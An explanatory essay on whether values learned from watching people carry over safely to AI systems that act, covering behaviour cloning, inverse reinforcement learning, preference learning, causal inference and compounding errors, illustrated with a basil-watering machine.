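# Can values learned by watching people safely guide a system that acts?

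## What is learned by watching, and what changes when the watcher acts?

Learning from passive observation means learning from a record of what others did, said or judged, without acting or asking questions. AI systems learn a good deal about human values this way, from logs of people driving cars or steering robot arms, from files in which people marked one answer as better than another, and from ordinary text. The method is cheap, and nobody gets hurt during the learning. The difficulty comes when someone puts the system to work, because its actions change what happens next. It then runs into situations that its record may not contain, including some that exist only because it acted. Roboticists, statisticians of cause and effect, and the people who train language models have all faced some version of the question of whether values learned by watching still hold in those situations.

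### A plant on a windowsill

Suppose Ana keeps a basil plant in her kitchen, and a camera has filmed her looking after it for a year. She is about to go away, and a small machine with a water tank will take over. The situation, which most papers call the state, is whether the soil is dry, moist or waterlogged each morning. The two possible actions are watering the plant and leaving it alone. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action taken in one situation leads to each possible next situation. For example, watering dry soil might make it moist the next morning nine times in ten, while watering moist soil usually waterlogs it. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation, and Ana's is roughly "water when dry". A reward function assigns a number to situations, actions or outcomes, as a formal stand-in for what someone values. Hers might give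 1 point for a moist morning, 0 for a dry one and minus 5 for a waterlogged one.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard formal version of this picture, the Markov decision process. The next situation depends only on the present one and the action. The total score of a run is the first reward plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, four moist mornings in a row are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total. The setting is idealised because it assumes a finite list of situations that are all in plain view, which isn't quite true even of Ana's kitchen.

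### What the machine can take from the film

The simplest thing to learn from watching is a policy. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions that a person, the expert, took in them. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats this as ordinary supervised learning, in which the fitting procedure adjusts the policy until its actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible on average. If Ana watered on 97 of 100 dry mornings, the clone will water on about 97 per cent of dry mornings, reproducing her lapses. Cloning can also pick up skills that are hard to put into words. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. But if Ana never overwatered the basil, the demonstrations contain no waterlogged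 mornings, and the fitting procedure does not determine what the clone does on one. Such a difference between the recorded situations and those the policy meets in use is called a distribution shift. Coverage is how well the record contains the situations and actions that a policy would lead to.

A second possibility is to look for the reward function behind the behaviour. Ng and Russell set out this problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, in 2000, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still counts it, with behaviour cloning, as one of the two primary approaches to imitation. Its appeal is that a purpose may carry over to a new kitchen where a habit would not. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with a Bayesian version. It starts from a candidate reward function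 and calculates, for every situation s and action a, a quantity Q(s, a): the total score to expect from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. It then assumes that the expert chose each action with probability

P(a in s) = exp(c·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c·Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and c expresses how close to optimal the expert is. With c = 1, if watering is worth 2 points more than leaving the plant alone, Ana should water about 88 per cent of the time. Candidates that make her recorded choices likely gain weight and the others lose it, and after many candidates the learner has a spread of plausible reward functions. (There is usually more than one left, however long the film.) The calculation of Q also needs the dynamics, so a learner that is wrong about what water does to soil will be wrong about what Ana wants.

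Both methods need somebody who can do the task. Preference learning needs only somebody who can recognise it done well: it infers a reward function from people's comparisons between recorded behaviours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which was better. About an hour of such judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The step from judgements to scores goes through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every item has a hidden score r and that the chance of preferring A to B is

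P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring option a 73 per cent chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88. Christiano and colleagues set a clip's score, r, to the sum of the rewards along it, and compared the result to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points estimates who will win. Training chooses the reward function that makes the recorded judgements most probable. Their learner was active, because it kept producing new clips for people to compare, but a passive learner can fit a reward function the same way from a finished set of comparisons.

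Bradley-Terry is now the dominant approach to learning preferences for language models, according to *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026). It underlies both reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers first fit a reward model and then train the language model to score well on it, and direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. This matters for a system that will act, because comparisons can show that one answer is better than another without showing whether either is acceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls a reward model a proxy, not an absolute measuring device.

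### Seeing and doing

In the film, Ana waters her basil more on hot days, when it droops by the afternoon whether or not she waters it. Drooping is therefore more common on days when she watered. In symbols, P(droop | water), the probability of drooping given that one observes watering, is higher than P(droop | no water). A machine that mistook this correlation for the effect of watering would not water the basil, and the plant would die.

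The machine needs P(droop | do(water)), the probability of drooping if something sets the watering from outside, whatever the weather. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention, and the notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Heat is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither causes the other. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference between observing and intervening with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Seeing the sprinkler running gives evidence about the season, but switching it on by hand cuts the link between the two, so the calculation must drop that link too.

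*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example with invented numbers. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70 per cent of the resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Resistance usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, so the records show that 74 per cent of treated patients survive and only 32 per cent of untreated ones. Yet if everybody got the drug, only 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody got it, 40 per cent would. Under the doctors' own practice, about 44 per cent survive, which is better than under either blanket rule. A machine that copied the doctors, including their use of blood pressure readings,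 would do about as well as they do. A machine that learned from the same records but mistook the difference in survival rates for the effect of the drug might treat everybody, and survival would fall to 25 per cent.

Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. The first, seeing, covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another, P(y | x). The second, doing, covers the effects of actions, P(y | do(x)), which randomised trials can estimate. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened to particular people had things been different, given what did happen. In the drug example, about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. No trial could measure that figure directly, because no one can observe how a patient who died untreated would have fared with the drug. The figure comes from the full list of causes and effects, which a doctor would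 not have but which is known here because the example is invented.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level, in any quantity, are almost never enough to answer all the questions at the next, a result called the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. "Almost never" means that a causal system drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such systems has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for every system there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some action.

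At each of two imaginary clinics, half the patients get a treatment, half recover, and recovery is statistically independent of treatment. At the first clinic, the treatment does nothing. At the second, it would cure a quarter of all patients, but none of them receive it, so treating everybody would raise recovery from one half to three quarters. Nobody could tell from the patients' files which clinic is which.

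Bareinboim and colleagues add that their theorem applies only to data used without causal assumptions. With such assumptions, data can often answer questions about actions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, list three assumptions that would be enough for datasets of comparisons: (1) the recorded choice is the one the person would make if given that pair; (2) nothing unrecorded affects both which pairs people see and how they judge them; and (3) every combination of a question and two answers had some chance of appearing. The second assumption fails easily. Medical experts ask more technical questions than lay people and also prefer more technical answers, so when users write their own questions, a group's taste in answers can be mistaken for an effect of how the question is worded.

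### Other people's actions are interventions too

Records of human behaviour can include interventions, which is a reason not to class them all as "seeing". When Ana tips water into the pot, she intervenes, and the film shows what followed. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that reading a scientific paper instead of writing it does not make its data observational. They trained an agent by behaviour cloning on records of an expert who first set each of five variables in turn, to find out which affected which, and then used the answer to reach a goal. In every training record, one particular variable had no influence on another. They then tested the agent on new systems in which that influence was the strongest. The agent ran the experiments, found the link and scored close to the best possible.

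The result corrects the view that passive learners can learn only correlations, but the systems were small and tidy, and the agent had to be free to experiment once it was in use. That freedom is harmless when the agent is changing five numbers on a screen, but riskier when it is treating patients. Most recorded actions are also poor experiments. An experimenter sets a variable by a fixed plan or a coin toss, whereas Ana waters because of things like the heat or the feel of the soil, and any reasons the camera misses act as confounders. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) traces the difficulty of learning from someone else's recorded actions to unobserved confounders of this sort. A record of human action does hold causal information, but how much a learner can extract depends on how fully the record captures the person's reasons.

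### What "safely" could mean

To ask whether learned values transfer safely is to ask for a standard, and researchers have used at least three.

One approach is to match the person's results. Abbeel and Ng gave a method for this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), for cases where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as moist mornings and litres of water used. If the learner's expected feature totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its expected score is also within ε of the expert's for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The learner therefore does not need to find the right weights. But the guarantee covers only the listed features, so it does not cover water stains on the floorboards if they are left off the list.

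A looser standard is that the system never does much worse than the person would. Brown and Niekum imagine a hospital robot that has watched people help patients out of bed and will now do the lifting itself. Before anyone uses the robot, they want an upper bound on its shortfall that holds with high confidence. If the bound is too high, the robot should ask for more examples. They measure the shortfall against the best possible policy under the expert's unknown reward, which is at least as demanding as comparing the robot with the expert. To get the bound, they calculate the shortfall under many plausible reward functions and take a value near the worst. Which reward functions count as plausible depends on an assumed model of how the expert chooses, so the bound is only as reliable as that model.

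Neither standard deals well with rare disasters, because an average can hide them. A machine could keep the basil as healthy as Ana does for years and still flood the flat downstairs once. The remaining standard is to avoid outcomes that people would reject. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines this without a reward function, requiring that any event that would have been unlikely with the human in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. The imitator achieves this partly by handing decisions back to the human when it is unsure, so it is not a purely passive learner. A passive learner might still find clues in the record to what people dread. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) uses the fact that people take more care when a catastrophe is possible, for instance by slowing a robot down near a bystander, to distinguish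 catastrophic outcomes from merely unwelcome ones. A machine can also avoid disasters but fail at its task, for example by never opening its tap and letting the plant die.

### Ways to fail

Transfer can go wrong in several ways, whichever standard one picks. The machine may have the wrong reasons, watering when the kitchen lamp is on because Ana always switched it on first (researchers call this causal confusion). It may lack information that she had, such as how the soil felt. Her values may be ambiguous, since a year of regular watering fits both a love of basil and a promise to the neighbour who gave it to her. A machine that searches for the highest score can also optimise beyond the data, choosing an action that scores well only because the record has no example of how it turns out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine and colleagues, 2020) stresses this problem. Finally, the machine's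 actions may have consequences that people watering their own plants never faced. Ten thousand such machines could empty a town's reservoir on a hot morning.

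## Why can a system that predicts people well fail once it acts?

Copying Ana is easiest if the machine has sensors for everything she took into account and she always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose both are true. The developers train a clone and run the usual test, comparing its choices with hers on film they kept out of the training. The clone's choice differs from Ana's on 1 morning in 1,000. That score would be nearly enough to show that a program that sorts photographs works well, but it isn't enough for a machine that acts, because each mistake changes the situations the machine meets next, and because a clone can score well by relying on the wrong cues.

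### How small errors add up

The machine's error rate, e, was measured on mornings that resulted from Ana's own care. Suppose the machine runs for T mornings, and each morning's damage is 0 if the basil is fine and at most 1 if it isn't. If a mistake spoiled only the morning on which it happened, the expected total damage would be at most Te, or 0.1 bad mornings in 100 when e is 0.001.

A mistake can spoil later mornings too. If the clone waters moist soil, the pot is waterlogged the next day. Ana's film never shows a waterlogged pot, so the clone may well water it again. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such damage can grow with the square of the length of the run. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the bound in a compact form.

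Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what Ana would have done, so it has met exactly the mornings she would have met. The chance that the first mistake falls on a particular morning is therefore no more than the clone's error rate on Ana's version of that morning, and these rates average e. Over T mornings, the chance of any mistake at all is at most Te. After a mistake, the worst that can happen is that every remaining morning is bad, which costs at most T. Multiplying the two gives

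J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²e,

where J is the expected total cost of a run.

Suppose the chance of a first mistake is 1 in 1,000 every morning and a waterlogged pot never recovers. The expected number of bad mornings is about 4.9 over 100 mornings and 18.8 over 200, so it nearly quadruples when the run doubles. If a mistake affected only the morning it happened, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. The bound gives 10 and 40, roughly twice the true values, because it treats every first mistake as if it had happened on the first morning.

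Much depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. Let u be the largest extra loss, over the rest of the run, that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If Ana could nurse a waterlogged pot back in three days, u would be about 3. Ross and colleagues proved that the total extra loss is then at most uTe, which grows only in proportion to T, the length of the run. But e has to be the clone's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, because a pot that could recover in three days will stay waterlogged if the clone waters it every morning. That rate can't be measured from a film of Ana. The DAgger algorithm, also from Ross and colleagues, gets it by having the expert say what to do in those situations.

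*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the quadratic growth as an inability to get back on track after a mistake. A better fitting procedure doesn't always fix this. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) compares learners that use only recordings with learners that can try out their policies, and proves lower bounds on the error of each kind. The gap between the two kinds comes from what the learner has access to, not from the choice of algorithm.

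### If the learner can represent the expert exactly

A well-trained clone's shortfall relative to the expert need not grow quadratically with the length of a run, T, even though the bound permits it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied the case where the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's own, a condition called realizability. They found that if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, cloning matches the guarantees previously proved only for learners that can question the expert. The shortfall then grows in proportion to T, or doesn't grow with T at all if the range of possible total scores is the same for runs of any length.

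We can count whole runs instead of single mornings. If a candidate policy would depart from Ana's behaviour somewhere in a fraction p of runs, the chance that it matches her in all n recorded runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). With a million candidates and 1,000 recorded runs, the chance that any candidate with p above 1.84 per cent matches every recording is at most 1 in 100. So a clone that reproduces every recording will almost certainly behave exactly like Ana throughout at least 98 per cent of new runs, whether a run lasts ten mornings or ten thousand. A run that goes wrong adds a loss of at most T, so the expected extra loss is at most about 0.018T.

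The older inequality is still true, but it is based on a given error rate per step and the worst case for where the errors fall. It doesn't account for the extra chances a longer recording offers to catch a bad candidate. Foster and colleagues train with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a candidate for giving a low probability to something the expert did. Their proof extends this reasoning to experts whose choices are partly random.

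But if the learner's network is too simple to represent Ana's policy, some error remains no matter how long the film is. The learner must also use one policy for the whole run to avoid quadratic growth, because fitting a separate policy for each morning gives it far more to learn. Quadratic growth can also return when the expert is partly random, like the real Ana, who skips 3 dry mornings in 100. Foster and colleagues proved that no method avoids this growth for such experts in general, though it disappears under a condition similar to recoverability.

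Foster and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. They trained clones of a simulated two-legged walker and of an agent playing the Atari game Beam Rider, and varied the length of the runs. With scores adjusted for length, the gap between clone and expert stayed the same or shrank as runs got longer. Small tests on generated text gave mostly the same result. They still think it likely that cloning is sometimes unstable in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain when.

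### When actions come in degrees

Ana's machine either waters or doesn't, so a clone can match her exactly. A clone controlling a robot arm has to set how far each joint turns, and its angles can be close to the expert's but will practically never equal them to the last decimal place. Counting exact matches is therefore useless, and the argument about whole runs, which depends on that count, doesn't apply.

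Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a policy can closely match an expert's recordings and still make much larger errors when it acts. They assumed a smooth and predictable expert and a stable system, meaning one in which the effects of a small push die away quickly, both when the system is left alone and when the expert is steering. In some systems of this kind, any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and returns a simple smooth policy makes exponentially larger errors in use than on the recordings. For example, a deviation that grows by 10 per cent a step is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, so a thousandth of a millimetre becomes about 14 millimetres.

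A learned policy's small errors can grow even when the system it controls is stable on its own. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that can't be told apart from the recordings, like the two clinics with identical files. Each expert's steering keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other. Both systems are stable, so doing nothing would be safe in either, but it wouldn't match the recordings. A smooth policy that does match them makes at least one of the systems unstable, and its small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random commands, or none at all, did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the long run.

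The theorem covers cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning (learning a high-scoring policy from a fixed record), provided the learner has no further contact with the system. So inferring what the expert wants doesn't automatically avoid the problem. The proof depends on the learner not knowing the system's dynamics, and a learner that knew them could in principle avoid the problem. If the system itself may be unstable, like a stick balanced on a fingertip, no method that has only the recordings can avoid exponential growth in error, whatever kind of policy it returns. These are worst-case results, which prove that some systems have this problem but not that every robot arm does.

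Robots trained by imitation do work, and Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain part of the reason. Many current systems use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out before taking a new observation. In a system that is stable without corrections from the policy, errors grow only because a small deviation changes the policy's next action, which enlarges the deviation. Carrying out several actions without a new observation interrupts that loop and gives the disturbance time to fade. Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth in such systems. Many robot arms come close to this kind of stability because a fast low-level controller already keeps the hand near the position the policy specifies.

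Disturbing the expert provably helps for systems that need steering. While recording some of the demonstrations, someone adds random noise to the expert's actions, so that the expert drifts slightly off course and the record shows the corrections. One round of this is enough, without going back to the expert, as long as the expert can recover from small disturbances. In simulations of a running robot called HalfCheetah, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that consult the expert repeatedly.

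The learner still only watches in this arrangement, but someone has to disturb the driver's steering during the recording. No processing of the original recordings could replace those disturbances, because the result for unstable systems applies to every algorithm. Recordings of a very skilled expert can even be unhelpful, because they contain so few recoveries from errors.

### Right for the wrong reason

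*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a kind of error in clones that is more systematic than bad luck. Suppose two systems learn to drive by copying a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded braking well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light is an effect of braking. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is still off, so the car drives on.

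Switching the light on by hand, an intervention written do(light on), would not make the human driver brake. P(brake | light on) is high, but P(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than P(brake | do(light off)). Causal confusion means relying on a cue like this light, which correlates with the expert's choices but doesn't cause them. An odd symptom is that extra information makes the clone worse.

de Haan and colleagues produced the symptom on purpose. They used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, a one-legged simulated robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One set of clones had the previous action as an extra input. For the simpler tasks it was one more number in the list describing the situation, and for the games it was a symbol drawn on the screen. The other set had random noise in place of that number, or the unaltered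 game picture. Networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

All the clones predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When they had to act, the clones that didn't receive the previous action as an input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The clones that did receive it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the clone that received the previous action predicted the expert better but played worse. The experts were trained AI agents, not people, and the misleading cue was added deliberately, so these experiments show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

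For evidence from a less artificial setting, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained two models to imitate driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one model's input included the car's recent path.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
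| Interventions (lower is better) | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions (lower is better) | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the model that predicted better drove worse. The collision counts vary widely (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), but its other driving measures were also worse. The comparison doesn't show what in the history made the clone drive worse.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that such a system may fail because it learns to repeat the expert's previous action. They expect this when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the last action from its recent inputs. For example, a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. In a recording of 200 frames with a single change from brake to throttle, the rule "do what you did last" is wrong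 only once, an error rate of 0.5 per cent, but a car that follows it from the red light never moves.

To check that clones do this, Wen and colleagues measured how well the last nine actions predict the next one in six simulated robots. In all six, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The squared prediction error was about a third as large for HalfCheetah and about one thirty-eighth as large for a simulated humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started running, and a walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating its previous movement. The inertia problem in driving is similar. A clone that has the car's speed as an input learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

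A passive learner may not be able to find the true causes even by analysing the record more carefully. de Haan and colleagues tried a standard kind of test on MountainCar, which measures how much each input reveals about the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. Before that adjustment, the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the action, and the planted cue shared 0.654, more than one of the real causes. After it, all three figures fell below 0.03, so none of the inputs would count as a cause under this test. This happens because the previous situation and action completely determine the next situation in this game, which leaves nothing for the test to detect. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't change that. Their remedy was to act, by trying out candidate policies or questioning the expert.

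### A dispute about confounders

de Haan and colleagues called the previous situation and action a confounder. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object that everything in these experiments is in plain view. By the usual definition, a situation s and an action a are unconfounded when P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s), so that creating a situation and happening upon it lead to the same action. If s includes the road, the pedestrian and the brake light, that equation holds. A driver facing an empty road with the light on doesn't brake, whoever switched the light on.

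With unlimited data containing every kind of situation, and a model able to represent the expert, cloning would therefore find the right policy. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the failure is distribution shift, brought on by limited data or a limited model and made worse by feedback. A clone brakes by mistake, its last action is now "brake", and so it brakes again. They divide imitation problems into three regimes:

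- **Easy:** the learner can represent the expert's policy. With enough data, the error e goes to zero, and plain cloning works.
- **Goldilocks:** the learner cannot represent the policy exactly, so some error remains, but the expert visits every situation that the clone will reach, if only rarely.
- **Hard:** some error remains, and the clone reaches situations that the expert never visits. Only further interaction with the expert can prevent quadratic growth, and only if mistakes are recoverable.

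For the Goldilocks regime they proved

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + min(TCue, T²e).

J, T and u mean what they did before, and e is the error rate in the expert's situations. C is the largest ratio between how often the clone meets a situation and how often the expert does. If the pot is waterlogged on 2 per cent of the clone's mornings and 0.1 per cent of Ana's, C is at least 20. The clone's error rate in its own situations is at most C times its error rate in Ana's. The loss from each error is at most u, so over T mornings the total is at most TCue. For 1,000 mornings with e = 0.001, C = 20 and u = 3, TCue is 60, while T²e is 1,000. If the clone gets into situations that Ana hardly ever met, C becomes so large that T²e is the smaller of the two, and the first term no longer lowers the bound.

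In this regime, Spencer and colleagues can reduce the growth to order Te by giving more weight to the parts of the demonstrations that resemble the situations the clone reaches. To find those situations, they have to let the clone act in a simulator, though they don't have to ask the expert any questions.

They also trained clones on 25 demonstrations per task, with and without the previous action as an input. On MountainCar the extra input did no harm. The clone averaged −105.4 with it and −107.8 without it, compared with −99.6 for the expert (higher is better). This is evidence that including the previous action doesn't have to cause the failure seen earlier on MountainCar, and they attribute such failures to weaker training and unsuitable models. On two other tasks, however, the score fell when the input was added, from 5,349 to 4,451 on a simulated walker and from 3,353 to 2,919 on a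 four-legged robot called Ant. Both results varied a lot between runs.

Spencer and colleagues are right that "confounding" is the wrong word for the clone's problem. Earlier braking helps cause both the lit dashboard and the present braking, so it confounds those two variables when they are considered alone. But the clone's input also includes the pedestrian, and no confounding remains given the whole input. Spencer and colleagues are also right that the fix need not involve searching for causes, at least in simple simulations with a capable network.

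Their reassurance about unlimited data holds only if every combination of cues appears in the data. The frames that distinguish a good driver from a copycat are those in which a pedestrian has appeared and the brake light is still off. They are rare in any recording, since a competent driver brakes at once. If a combination never occurs, P(a | s) is undefined for it, and recording more of the same kind of driving won't help. De Haan and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because developers need to know how the expert would act if the cues disagreed, which is a question about an intervention even if nobody calls the cue a confounder.

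With T = 200 and e = 0.005, T²e is 200, so the old bound allows a clone this accurate to fail at every step. Relying on the wrong cue, as the copycat car does, is one way this can happen, because it concentrates a small average error on the few moments that determine what happens afterwards. Both groups agree that testing on held-out demonstrations cannot detect this. Spencer and colleagues also accept that a cause hidden from the learner would be a true confounder, and that cloning would then fail even with unlimited data.

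### Robot learning in 2025 and 2026

Chunking does a lot to stop small errors from growing, but it doesn't stop a policy from relying on irrelevant things. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a chunking policy to make a simulated two-armed robot pick up a cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes were in the scene during training. When the researchers removed them, which should have made the task easier, performance dropped sharply. They recovered much of the lost performance by training the policy with various image features switched off and then testing which selection worked best, so their remedy also involves acting.

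*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives a kitchen example of the same problem. If a coffee cup always stands beside a bowl during the demonstrations, a robot may learn to reach for the place next to the bowl, and then it cannot make coffee once the bowl is gone. The proposed solution is to get more information from the teacher rather than from closer analysis of the recordings. People attach markers to the objects that matter and describe in words what they are doing. In a user study, people needed fewer demonstrations and less time overall to teach a task this way.

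*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contains the most recent survey of these failures. Besides the copycat and inertia problems, it lists robots misled by clutter, general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction, and models that hardly react when the wording of an instruction changes. Asking the expert is a general but burdensome remedy; otherwise, each case has so far needed its own fix. The paper describes the problem, whether it is called causal confusion or distribution shift, as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

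Guo and colleagues kept a large robot model fixed and trained a small add-on to correct it, using moments when a human operator took over. The add-on learns the difference between the operator's action and the model's. They proved that giving it the model's action as an input makes the task equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, because the add-on can cancel the model's action and must then produce the whole movement itself. More data doesn't change this equivalence, but the practical harm comes from making a small network with few examples do a large model's job. Spencer and colleagues gave a similar diagnosis in 2021. When Guo and colleagues left out the model's action and used two hours of human data, the success rate on plugging a connector into a real socket rose from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent.

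The same work shows how much the general ability of robots has improved. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, succeeded on 99.6 per cent of selected tasks in the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus with only careful prompting. Robots still have trouble when they touch objects, where a few millimetres decide the outcome, and in scenes that differ from the training data in lighting, camera position or clutter.

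### What a copy reveals about someone's values

A faithful copy has one advantage over a learned reward function. The T²e bound holds for every per-step cost between 0 and 1, including costs nobody has written down, whereas the apprenticeship guarantee of Abbeel and Ng covers only listed features. A clone that nearly always does what Ana does will keep water off the floorboards about as well as she does, even if nobody knows she cares about them. When the choices are few, the situations are familiar and the model is good enough, a system can act on a person's values by copying her, without those values being identified.

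For the same reason, the copy is poor evidence of what those values are. A clone that brakes when a dashboard light comes on can match a driver who brakes for pedestrians on almost every recorded frame. A policy lists actions but doesn't rank outcomes, so a clone that encounters its first waterlogged pot can't work out that Ana would want it dry. Someone who knew that she wanted healthy basil and understood what water does to soil could easily work it out.

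Developers can learn something about which cues a clone relies on by changing its inputs, which they can't do with recorded film. They can switch on the brake light when the road is empty, or take the bowl off the counter, and see whether the clone's action changes. This is easy in a simulator, but the tester has to think of the right cue to change. de Haan and colleagues summarised each Pong image in 30 numbers, any combination of which could be the causes of the expert's action. That makes more than a billion possible sets of causes, even for a very simple video game.

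## What if the people watched knew something the system cannot see?

Before Ana waters her basil, she pushes a finger into the soil. The camera doesn't record what she feels, so she can water the plant one morning and leave it the next, even though the two mornings look identical on film. More recordings of the same kind won't show why. The missing information is often a confounder, because people tend to act on facts that also affect the outcome.

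### A prize, a frog and two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The record shows which box she opened and what was inside, but not what she knew. She opens box 1 in half the recorded games and box 2 in the other half, and she finds the prize every time.

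A system that only predicts does well here. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once she opens box a, it predicts a prize with certainty, so P(prize | a) = 1. This is correct because her choice reveals where the prize is.

Now the system plays in her place. It follows its own predictions, which means picking at random, and it happens to pick box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated hers, Bayes' rule gives

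P(prize in box 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in it, and if it weren't. They don't apply to the system, which chose blindly. It is now certain of a prize, and it would have been just as certain with box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Treating the action as an intervention takes the expert's chances out of the formula, and the system keeps the even odds it started with:

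P(prize | do(a)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

Even with the correction, the system still loses half its games because it lacks what the expert knew. But it no longer treats its own guess as evidence about where the prize is, which matters as soon as there is a second try.

Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The recorded expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other given arm, should fall to a third, because a loss is three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best one. But an imitator that mistakes its own pull for the expert's also multiplies those odds by 6, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other, so the odds double. The probability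 that arm 3 is the best rises from 20 to 33 per cent, when it should have dropped to about 8.

Such an imitator settled on bad arms in two of three runs. In one run, it pulled a bad arm 19 times out of 20. When the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms, and by the end of each run it was mostly pulling the best one. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports the same fault in a trained model that had to open a padlock whose last five digits changed from game to game. Training the model further on its own attempts reduced the fault.

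Someone has to know the causal structure to use the correction. If a stagehand slipped the prize into whichever box the player chose, the record would look the same, but opening a box would determine where the prize is, and P(prize | do(a)) would be 1.

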